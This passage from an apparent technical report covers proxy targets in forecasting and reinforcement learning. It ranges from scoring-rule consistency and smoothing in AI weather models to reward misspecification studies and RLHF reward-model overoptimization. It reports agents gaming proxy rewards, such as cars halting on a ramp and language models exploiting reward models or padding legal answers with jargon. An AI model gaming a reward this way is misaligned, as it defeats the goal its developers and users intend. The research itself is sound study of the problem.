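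Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a scoring function consistent for a summary, such as the mean, if reporting that summary always gives the best expected score. If t is the summary, x any other forecast and Y the uncertain outcome, the condition is

E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)]

Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. To show what happens when the score doesn't match the summary being forecast, Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process and reported the true mean each day, while another forecast 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had a slightly lower absolute error than the informed one (0.96 against 0.97) and a percentage error about one-eighteenth as large. A third forecaster, who always forecast 5, had the lowest relative error, which divides the error by the forecast instead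 of the outcome. Of these four scores, only squared error, which is consistent for the mean, ranked the informed forecaster first. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the score in advance, or asking for a particular summary and using a score that is consistent for it.

These results also apply when the training target is an index. For a single pollutant, squared AQI error is not consistent for the mean concentration, which is why minimising it gave a forecast of 7.1 µg/m3 when the mean was 9. Absolute AQI error is consistent for the median concentration.

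### The double penalty

Suppose a storm is certain to raise the wind by 10 m/s in one of five neighbouring places, each equally likely. A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong place has a total squared error of 200, with 100 for the missed storm and 100 for the false one. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Forecasting the full storm in one place gives an expected error of 160, while forecasting no storm gives an error of 100. Forecasting a 2 m/s increase in all five places gives the lowest error, 80, although that forecast contains no storm.

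Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give the general rule. If the real weather has a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the real weather, the expected squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ

If a forecast has the correct mean, its mean squared error divided by the variance of the observations is 1 + σ² − 2σρ, where σ is the forecast's standard deviation divided by that of the observations, and ρ is the correlation between the two. This error is lowest when σ = ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a forecast that varies as much as the observations has an error of 1.0, no better than always forecasting the average, while one that varies half as much has an error of 0.75. Small features are usually harder to predict than large ones, especially several days ahead, so training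 on squared error smooths them most.

The first generation of machine-learned global weather models showed this effect clearly. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, matched or beat the leading physics-based model on many scores up to ten days ahead. But when Subich and colleagues tested it on 2022 weather, its five-day forecasts were missing a quarter of the real energy in features with a wavelength of about 1,250 km, and more in smaller ones. It predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones well, since large-scale winds steer them, but made the storms too weak.

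More training on the same loss did not steadily increase the smoothing. Subich and colleagues followed a coarser version of GraphCast during training and looked at temperature features about 400 km across. The model quickly smoothed them to about the level that its limited skill justified, then restored some of the detail as its skill improved. When they extended training to forecasts up to 72 hours ahead, smoothing increased at longer lead times. The loss has its minimum at a smooth forecast, so the smoothing doesn't look like over-optimisation.

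Smoothing persists in newer models trained this way. In *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026), models trained on squared error to predict satellite images one to three hours ahead lost detail below about 100 km, and lost more the further ahead they forecast. Judging finished forecasts by squared error can also favour a smooth model over a sharper one, and *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) warns about this in comparisons of AI and physics-based models. The AI models' advantage may not come from smoothing alone. According to Subich and colleagues, GraphCast's developers allowed for optimal blurring in their tests and still found real skill.

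Scores that allow for small displacements reduce the problem but don't remove it. The fractions skill score compares the fraction of a neighbourhood where an event was forecast with the fraction where it occurred, so a forecast that puts a storm slightly out of place can still get credit. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score* (2026) finds that forecasts that are too uniform still get better fractions skill scores.

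Smoothing can also distort an index that a forecaster calculates from a model's output. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026) tested four AI models on ten tornado events. One of its measures was the K Index, which combines temperature and humidity at several heights to indicate the potential for thunderstorms. All four models tended to underpredict high K Index values at longer lead times. The models weren't trained on the index, and the study doesn't isolate the training loss as the cause.

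For the AQI, the double penalty is an argument against training on concentrations with squared error. Suppose a smoke plume will bring 100 µg/m3 of PM2.5 to one of five monitors, each equally likely, and leave 10 µg/m3 at the others. The best squared-error forecast is 28 µg/m3 at every monitor, which is right on average at each one. But the worst monitor sets the city's AQI, which is certain to be 182, and the forecast gives only 86, so it is useless for an alert based on that monitor. A model trained directly on the city's AQI could learn to predict 182 without knowing where the plume will go.

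### Losses that restore detail

Subich and colleagues changed the loss so that smoothing no longer pays. They split each forecast map into patterns of different sizes. If a and b are the strengths of the forecast and real patterns at one size, and r is their correlation, the two losses are

squared error = (a − b)² + 2ab(1 − r)

modified loss = (a − b)² + 2 max(a², b²)(1 − r)

In the ordinary squared-error loss, a model can reduce the second term by reducing a, but in the modified loss, reducing a below b doesn't reduce that term. With b = 1 and r = 0.5, reducing a from 1 to 0.5 lowers the ordinary loss from 1.0 to 0.75 but raises the modified loss from 1.0 to 1.25.

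The team retrained GraphCast briefly with this loss, using about 26 days of processor time on a single GPU, compared with roughly a year to train a comparable model from scratch. They report that its effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. This overstates the gain, because the first figure is the scale at which the old model had lost a quarter of the real energy, while the second is the scale at which the new model begins to have too much. But the maps were visibly sharper, and the cyclone forecasts no longer became steadily weaker than the reference analysis as lead time increased. Errors in cyclone position were about the same as before.

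To check whether the extra training was responsible, the team retrained two more copies, one on squared error and one on absolute error, for the same number of steps. Both still smoothed small features. The next table compares the versions five days ahead using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rates sets of forecasts and is lower for better ones. Each set contained nine forecasts from successive start times.

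| Version | Geopotential, 500 hPa | Temperature, 850 hPa | Humidity, 700 hPa | East–west wind, 850 hPa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| More training, squared error | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| More training, absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| More training, modified loss | 80.5 | 0.653 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

Geopotential measures the height of a pressure surface, and hPa is a unit of air pressure that marks the level in the atmosphere. The modified loss narrowly did best on two variables, but absolute error did better on humidity and wind. Short-range rain forecasts also became worse than the original's on this score. Subich and colleagues attribute this to rain being local and never negative, which makes it hard to represent well as a set of wave patterns. A fix that works for wind may therefore not work for smoke plumes, which are also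 local and never negative.

The other main approach is to forecast many possible outcomes and grade them together. A set of such forecasts is an ensemble. For members x_i and an outcome y, the CRPS is

CRPS = average of |x_i − y| − ½ × average of |x_i − x_j|

The second term rewards differences between members, so an ensemble doesn't improve its score by clustering around the average. In the rainfall example, an ensemble with members at 2, 4 and 24 mm has an expected score of 4.9. The best single amount, 4 mm, has a worse expected score of 7.3, because the CRPS of a single forecast is its absolute error. The CRPS is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

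The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trained an ensemble version of its AI model, AIFS, on a variant of this score. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) found that the AIFS trained on squared error lost small-scale detail as its forecasts went further ahead, while members of the new ensemble kept it. The ensemble also scored 5 to 20% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most upper-air variables.

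That experiment also offers a parallel to the AQI's uneven weights. The developers weighted errors in proportion to air pressure, so an error at 850 hPa counted 17 times as much as one at 50 hPa, high in the stratosphere. The model was worse than the physics-based ensemble at many of the highest levels. This weakness was smaller in a second version, which had a minimum weight of 0.2. The two versions also differed in resolution and ensemble size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, but the developers believe the weights caused the weakness. The result suggests that a model can forecast a quantity poorly when it has a small weight in the loss, even if the model predicts that quantity directly. Under an AQI loss, PM2.5 in the Unhealthy band would have the small weight.

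#### What the pointwise score leaves free

A CRPS calculated separately at each place doesn't measure whether the forecasts for different places are consistent with each other. Suppose a storm will hit exactly one of two towns, with equal chance. An ensemble in which half the members show it hitting both towns and half show it hitting neither gets the same score as a correct ensemble, in which half show it hitting one town and half the other, because each town's probability of being hit is 50% in both. The score can constrain how much the forecast varies at each place, but not how that variation divides between large and small features.

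Published results differ on how training on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) affects fine detail. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compared ten AI weather models and found that those trained on squared error lacked fine-scale energy, while those trained on the CRPS or by diffusion, a method that turns random noise into a forecast, preserved it. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that CRPS-trained models have too little fine detail. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) found too much fine detail in rainfall when its climate model was trained on the CRPS alone. The last two papers both added a loss term that scores patterns of different sizes separately.

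Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, compared twelve losses on small versions of ECMWF's model. The plain CRPS and an energy score both constrained small-scale variation poorly, although the energy score treats the whole map as one object and in theory has its unique best value at the true joint distribution. Losses that scored patterns of different sizes separately gave more realistic maps. The weights on the different sizes and variables mattered at least as much as the method of separating the sizes. The models had a coarse grid spacing of about 110 km, and the team notes that longer training or larger models might narrow the differences.

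When this comparison appeared in July 2026, ECMWF was already using a loss of this kind in its operational ensemble, *aifs ens 2.0*, which it put into operation on May 12, 2026. According to the model card, this version uses a multi-scale loss in place of the earlier CRPS variant.

Google's recent models suggest that a coarse grid doesn't necessarily make forecast cyclones too weak. ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026) reports that WeatherNext Cyclones, which uses a 28 km grid, forecasts storm tracks and intensity three days ahead about as accurately as older models did two days ahead. Google trained it on records of nearly 5,000 past storms as well as global weather data, so we can't attribute its success to the loss alone.

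Changing the training target can also help. Most AI weather models learn from an analysis, a reconstruction of the atmosphere that combines observations with a physics-based model. *WeatherNext 3*, the paper on Google's newest global model, points out that forecasts inherit any biases in the analysis. The model therefore also trains on satellite rain estimates and weather-station readings, and the paper reports much smaller errors at stations excluded from training. An analysis is not an index, but the result supports keeping measured quantities among the targets. For AQI forecasting, that would mean including the monitor readings.

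### Event scores and extreme days

Many users want to know only whether an event will happen, such as an AQI above 100. A common score for such forecasts is the critical success index (CSI), which despite its name is a score and not an index of physical quantities:

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The score leaves out days when the forecast correctly predicted no event, which would otherwise dominate it when the event is rare. Suppose that over 360 days a model correctly gives a 60% chance of an AQI above 100 on 20 days, 40% on 40 days and 1% on the remaining 300. An agency could issue alerts only when the event is more likely than not, or it could issue them on the 40% days as well. In each cell below, the first number is the expected count under the stricter rule and the second is the expected count under the looser one.

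| | AQI above 100 | AQI of 100 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 12 / 28 | 8 / 32 |
| No alert | 19 / 3 | 321 / 297 |

The CSI rises from 12/39 = 0.31 to 28/63 = 0.44, although the looser rule announces 60 events when only 31 occur. The underlying forecast has not improved at all. Adding an alert on a day with probability p raises the CSI whenever

p > CSI / (1 + CSI)

Since the CSI can't exceed 1, this limit is never above 50%. At a CSI of 0.44, it is 31%. Alerting every day would give a CSI of only 0.09.

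An agency may still be right to use the looser rule and issue alerts at low probabilities if missing a smoke day does far more harm than a needless warning. But it should set the threshold by weighing those harms, while the threshold that maximises the CSI depends on how common and how predictable bad air is at the site. A developer who selects AQI models by CSI may therefore choose one that predicts bad air too often, whether it was trained on the AQI or on concentrations.

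Judging forecasts only on the worst days creates a stronger incentive to exaggerate. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster’s Dilemma*, simulated an outcome with a predictable part and a random part. One forecaster reported the predictable part exactly, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to it every time.

| Forecast | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
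|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The highest outcomes mostly occur when the random part is also high, so even the best possible forecast looks too low on them. The extremist, who always predicts something close to a disaster, scores better on these outcomes. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because the public tends to judge forecasters only after a disaster.

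Ordinary averages give a handful of smoky days little weight, but choosing an AQI model by its error on those days alone would reward one that predicts extreme pollution too often. The breakdown by AQI category proposed in the previous section has the same weakness if the categories are based on observed air quality. It can help researchers find where errors occur, but they shouldn't use it to decide which model is better.

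Grouping days by the forecast instead avoids this bias when the forecasts are honest, but it gives a strategic forecaster another way to game the test. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) describes a hypothetical test of two rival systems on rainfall of at least 20 mm. If a forecast of 20 mm or more is enough to include a case, a developer can forecast 19.9 mm to exclude cases that would score badly. This would matter mainly where a contract or a ranking gives the developer a stake in the result.

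For forecasts of probabilities, Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring rules that emphasise extremes while counting every case. One such rule is a weighted CRPS. If F(z) is the forecast probability that a concentration is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 when the observed value y is at most z and 0 otherwise, the score is

∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

A developer can set the weight w(z) higher for dangerous concentrations.

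If w is the slope of the AQI formula, the weighted score for PM2.5 equals the CRPS of its sub-index, and the true distribution of concentrations still gets the best expected score. On the day when PM2.5 will be either 3 or 15 µg/m3, a model trained on the sub-index with squared error would forecast 7.1. A model that outputs probabilities and is trained with the CRPS would instead get its best expected score by giving both values their true probabilities. Errors in clean air still count most, but this no longer biases the best forecast. A CRPS on the overall AQI still can't prevent a model from swapping ozone and PM2.5.

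### Training on the Niño 3.4 index

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and affects weather around the world. La Niña is its cold counterpart. Forecasters track both with the Niño 3.4 index, the average departure of sea surface temperature from normal in the region 5°N–5°S, 120°W–170°W. Many different temperature maps give the same index value. Researchers have used the index as a training target for years.

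Errors can cancel in the average. If the western half of the region is 1.5 °C warmer than normal and the eastern half 0.5 °C warmer, the index is 1.0. A forecast with the two halves reversed also gives 1.0, so it has no index error. The location of the warming matters because there are at least two types of El Niño. *Physics captured by data-based methods in El Niño prediction* (2022) explains that the strongest warming can be in the eastern Pacific or further west, near the date line. *The World as a Graph* (2021) notes that most statistical methods predict only the index, so they don't show where the warming is.

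In other respects, Niño 3.4 is a much safer training target than the AQI. It is a weighted average of temperatures, so a model that learns the mean temperature at every point also gets the correct mean index, with no plug-in bias. Every point in the region contributes to the index and so receives a correction during training, whereas the AQI's maximum sends the whole correction to one pollutant. Evidence that an index target works for El Niño is therefore of little use for judging the harm from the AQI's maximum or breakpoints.

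Models trained on the index have predicted it well. *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (2025) describes a 2019 neural network by Ham and colleagues that took in maps of ocean temperature and heat content and returned only the Niño 3.4 index, without the spatial pattern. The network outperformed the best physics-based models at lead times beyond six months, and its correlation with the observed index stayed above 0.5 up to 17 months ahead.

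CTEFNet, a newer model in *Towards Long-Range ENSO Prediction with an Explainable Deep Learning Model* (2025), takes in 12 months of nine ocean and atmosphere fields and predicts the index for the next 24 months. Its loss measures only the error in the index. The paper calls this loss root mean squared error, but its formula takes the square root separately for each month, which makes it mean absolute error. If the code follows the formula, the model learns to predict the median index instead of the mean.

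Other researchers forecast temperatures and then calculate the index from them. *Diffusion Models Bridge Deep Learning and Physics in ENSO Forecasting* (2025) evaluates forecasts up to 30 months ahead on both the correlation of Niño 3.4 and the absolute error of sea surface temperature. Using both measures can show whether a model gets the index right but the temperatures wrong, which can't be checked when a model predicts only the index. Forecast skill declined after 2000, when El Niño's behaviour changed.

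None of these studies compares two otherwise identical networks, one trained on Niño 3.4 and the other on the temperature field. The published correlations come from different periods, inputs and designs, so they can't show which target gives the better index forecast. An index model can use all its capacity to fit the region's average, while a field model also has to fit temperatures that hardly affect that average. But the field provides many more training signals, which should help when the observed record contains only a few dozen El Niño events.

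Forecasts of another tropical index show that a model trained on weather fields can predict an index well. The Madden–Julian Oscillation is a band of cloud and wind disturbances that moves eastward around the tropics over several weeks. Lang, Alexe and colleagues calculated an index of it from the winds in their CRPS-trained forecasts for 2018 to 2022. These forecasts predicted the index better than ECMWF's physics-based model, although training had covered only the first three days of a forecast and never used the index. The study did not test a model trained on the index, which might have done even better.

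The index used to define El Niño can change, as air quality breakpoints can. *Distillation and Interpretability of Ensemble Forecasts of ENSO Phase using Entropic Learning* (2026) trains on the probabilities of three categories: El Niño above 0.5 °C, La Niña below −0.5 °C, and neutral in between. It uses a newer "relative" index, which subtracts the average warming of the whole tropics, then rescales the result. If the index region is 0.7 °C above normal and the tropics are 0.4 °C above normal, the month counts as El Niño under the old index, but its relative value is only 0.3 °C before rescaling. Converting a forecast of the old index to the new one requires a separate estimate of the tropical average, whereas both indices can be calculated from a forecast of the full tropical temperature field.

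Developers can also train a model on physical and derived quantities together. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) describes a model that generates ensembles of weather fields and of variables chosen for their use in decisions, both scored with the CRPS. As with joint forecasts of the pollutants, the two aims don't conflict in principle, because the true distribution gets the best expected score on both parts. A model of limited size might still have to give up some accuracy on one to improve the other.

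## Experiments that optimise an agent against a proxy reward

Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent changes the situation that its reward measures. It can therefore reach situations that the designer didn't consider when choosing the proxy, so training an agent is a harder test of a proxy than training a forecaster. Simulators suit this test because researchers can calculate both the proxy and the goal at every step, train the agent on the proxy alone, and see what happens to the goal.

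### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulators, covering road traffic, a pandemic, the blood glucose of a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward, they trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The last two columns of the table show whether performance on the intended goal fell, and whether it fell suddenly at some network size.

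| Simulator | Goal | Flaw in the proxy | Goal fell | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Uses mean speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health, economy, low political cost | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
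| Pandemic | Same | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Rewards survival and penalises shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Low cost of treatment | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The team designed these proxies to be flawed, so we can't use the five failures out of nine to estimate how often ordinary rewards fail. The four harmless cases show that a wrong reward needn't lead to bad behaviour. In Riverraid, agents with larger networks shot less but flew better, and earned more points by surviving to pass more checkpoints.

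In the pandemic simulator, the agent moves social-distancing rules up or down a five-step scale. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules may provoke unrest when few people are visibly ill. That judgement depends on how heavily the simulator weights unrest, and a public-health official might well prefer the larger networks' policy.

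Besides network size, training length and the precision of the agent's control affected the results. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalues smooth movement first improved performance on the goal and then harmed it, although the table lists that proxy as harmless. In the traffic simulator, giving the agent finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced performance on the goal.

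The agents exploited the proxy even when it was positively correlated with the goal. The team measured the correlation early in training and again when the proxy reward was highest. It usually fell but stayed clearly positive.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents without measuring the goal, by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller network that people had checked. Each detector did poorly on at least one task, where it had less than a 60% chance of ranking a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, compared with 50% for guessing.

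### Mean speed in place of commuting time

In one of the traffic tasks, cars from a ramp merge onto a busy highway. The agent controls some of the cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

An invented example shows why this scores higher on the proxy. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, each with 2.7 km to drive. If the ramp car merges, all 21 cars average 27 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 speed up to 30 metres per second.

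| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car waits until an hour has passed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed while it waits (m/s) | 27.0 | 28.6 |
| Travel time of the 20 highway cars (seconds) | 100 | 90 |
| Travel time of the ramp car (seconds) | 100 | 3,600 |
| Mean travel time (seconds) | 100 | 257 |

One stopped car can lower the mean speed only by a limited amount, because its speed can't fall below zero, but its travel time can grow without limit. The stopped car lowers the mean speed by 1.4 metres per second, and the faster highway traffic raises it by more than that. Stopping would shorten the average trip only if the ramp car still arrived within 300 seconds.

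Travel time is distance divided by speed, so it doesn't change linearly with speed. An average of speeds can't stand in for an average of travel times, much as an average of AQI values can't stand in for an average of concentrations. Unlike an AQI forecaster, the agent can seek out the traffic pattern in which the two averages disagree most.

The behaviour changed abruptly with network size, so a developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this. The proxy that measures speed only near the merge raises a further problem. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. A controller rewarded for the AQI could similarly move pollution away from the monitors.

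### A reference model in place of human judges

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from language models, which developers often train with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model, using those scores as a proxy for human judgement.

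Measuring human judgement throughout training would take a great many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI instead used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

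They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities of all answers are unchanged. For best-of-n it is

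KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

In both, α sets how fast the gold score first rises and β sets how strongly it bends down later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 22,000 answers would lower the gold score to 0.75, although the proxy score would be higher.

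The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. In Pan's simulators, by contrast, larger networks often exploited the proxy more, though the language-model test compared only two sizes.

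Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with such noise the gold score should keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and his co-authors suspect that optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, which is the extremal mechanism.

The gold model also limits what the experiment can show. It doesn't capture the difference between what human judges choose and what they want, such as when they choose an answer that only looks right. The gold and proxy models had similar designs, so they may share weaknesses that a person would notice. The experiment therefore measures how optimisation exploits the gap between two reward models. The gap between a reward model and people could be larger or have a different shape.

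### Later tests on language models

Later work has found the same rise and fall with other methods, including direct alignment, which trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from direct alignment, with quality measured by GPT-4's choices between answers. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

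The original study had found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. The largest average gain over the original model is then at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

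where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise this limit, and only more comparisons can.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, raising the amount of data, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score reached by any n up to 8,192. These peaks grew roughly in line with √(log M). If they were exactly proportional to it, 500 times as much data would improve the peak by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, however, the data hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M, as the two curves account for 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation. The rule held up when random noise changed a third of the labels, although log M fitted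 slightly better. The experiments reweighted answers that an existing model had already produced, and did not test human preferences or train a language model with reinforcement learning.

Two experiments from 2026 trained language models using rewards from checklists or other scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions and rewarded it according to a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The model's score on a separate, harder medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training proxy kept rising to 72%. In the paper's science task, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak. The paper tested models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

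*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a much larger loss in a model for legal questions. Training lowered its accuracy by 43 percentage points on 320 held-out examples, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Across three early checkpoints, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% as the proxy reward rose, although that is a difference of only 14 answers on 84 questions.

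A rise and fall isn't inevitable, however. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once as optimisation against the proxy increases. Whether optimisation lowers the true reward depends on whether the proxy's errors favour bad answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example of a harmless error. If the proxy always equals the true reward plus 5, it still ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the best of more answers can't lower the true reward.

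Optimising a proxy can also cause a failure that the overall score hides. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robots on rewards from models that judge images and found cases where task success rose while one specific kind of mistake became more common. A test that only checks whether the gold score falls would miss this. An AQI controller could fail the same way if its average effect on health improved while exposure to one pollutant grew.

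Developers can slow over-optimisation by collecting new preferences as the language model changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrained the reward model on all the accumulated data in each round and restarted the language model from its original state. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, with smaller gains in later rounds. Reward models that reason better are not necessarily harder to exploit, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

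These later studies show that over-optimisation still happens in recent language models, and none reports an outright failure to replicate the original result. However, the models whose size is given have at most 8 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are probably much larger. Most of the evidence also still relies on models or benchmarks as judges. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) goes back to human judges and tries to predict, before any optimisation, how much a small amount would improve people's ratings.

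### Keeping the agent close to known behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note that a designer usually chooses a proxy that correlates with the goal under some ordinary behaviour, such as human driving, which they call the base policy. They call a proxy *correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. They define reward hacking as optimising an agent for the proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

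This definition is less strict than the hackability test of Skalse and colleagues, because it allows proxy and goal to disagree in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. It also explains the traffic result. When cars followed a standard model of human driving, higher mean speeds went with shorter commutes. In their merging task, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between proxy and goal when they sampled the driving of agents trained on mean speed. The correlation that made speed a sensible proxy held only for ordinary driving, in which cars hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely.

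The remedy is to subtract a penalty from the proxy reward for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance by how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. If μ is that frequency for the new policy and μ_base for the base policy, the distance is the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average of (μ / μ_base − 1)

with the average taken over what the new policy does. Suppose the new policy spends half its time in a situation that takes up 10% of the base policy's time. Then χ² is 1.8 and the KL divergence is 0.5. If the situation took up only 0.1% of the base policy's time, the KL divergence would be 2.8, but χ² would be 249. The chi-squared penalty therefore discourages very unusual behaviour much more strongly.

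Their main theorem gives a minimum for the improvement in true reward. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

For example, if r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1, and χ² is 1.5, then the true gain is at least 0.33. If χ² exceeds 2.8, the theorem no longer guarantees any gain. The theorem also requires that the new policy enter only situations that the base policy sometimes enters.

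The usual KL penalty in RLHF compares only the probabilities of actions, so it can miss the effect of small changes that add up. An agent that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. The new penalty also covers glucose levels. Training on it takes more work because it can't be calculated directly, and the team had to train another network alongside the agent to estimate it.

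The table compares median true rewards from five training runs, where higher (less negative) is better. The first three columns of the chi-squared row use the penalty on situations and actions together. In RLHF the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because each answer is a single action.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
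| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than its base policy. The chi-squared penalty prevented this. In the traffic and glucose tasks, it achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task only 11%, perhaps because the best policies there are very different from the base policy. In traffic, a penalty on situations alone worked worse than the usual action penalty. In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was small compared with the variation between runs.

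The table shows each method at its best penalty strength, which the researchers found using the true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires the correlation r, which also depends on the true reward. The main comparison doesn't include early stopping alone, although the OpenAI experiments had found that a KL penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping would.

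These tests depend heavily on what the researcher calls the goal. In the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues treated patient health as the goal and a reward that favours cheaper insulin treatment as the proxy. Pan and colleagues had done the reverse, with a patient in mind who can't afford the safest treatment. In the RLHF test, the reference reward model stood in for human judgement, as in the OpenAI experiments. Laidlaw's team didn't train on it because they had found that an agent could exploit it too.

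A city could apply the same idea to a controller rewarded for lowering the AQI, with its existing rules for traffic and industry as the base policy. The penalty would then discourage mixtures of pollutants that rarely occur under those rules, such as low ozone with high PM2.5. This works only if the description of each situation includes the pollutant concentrations, because a penalty computed from the AQI alone is unaffected by changes in the mixture that leave the AQI the same.

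### Negative AQI as a reward

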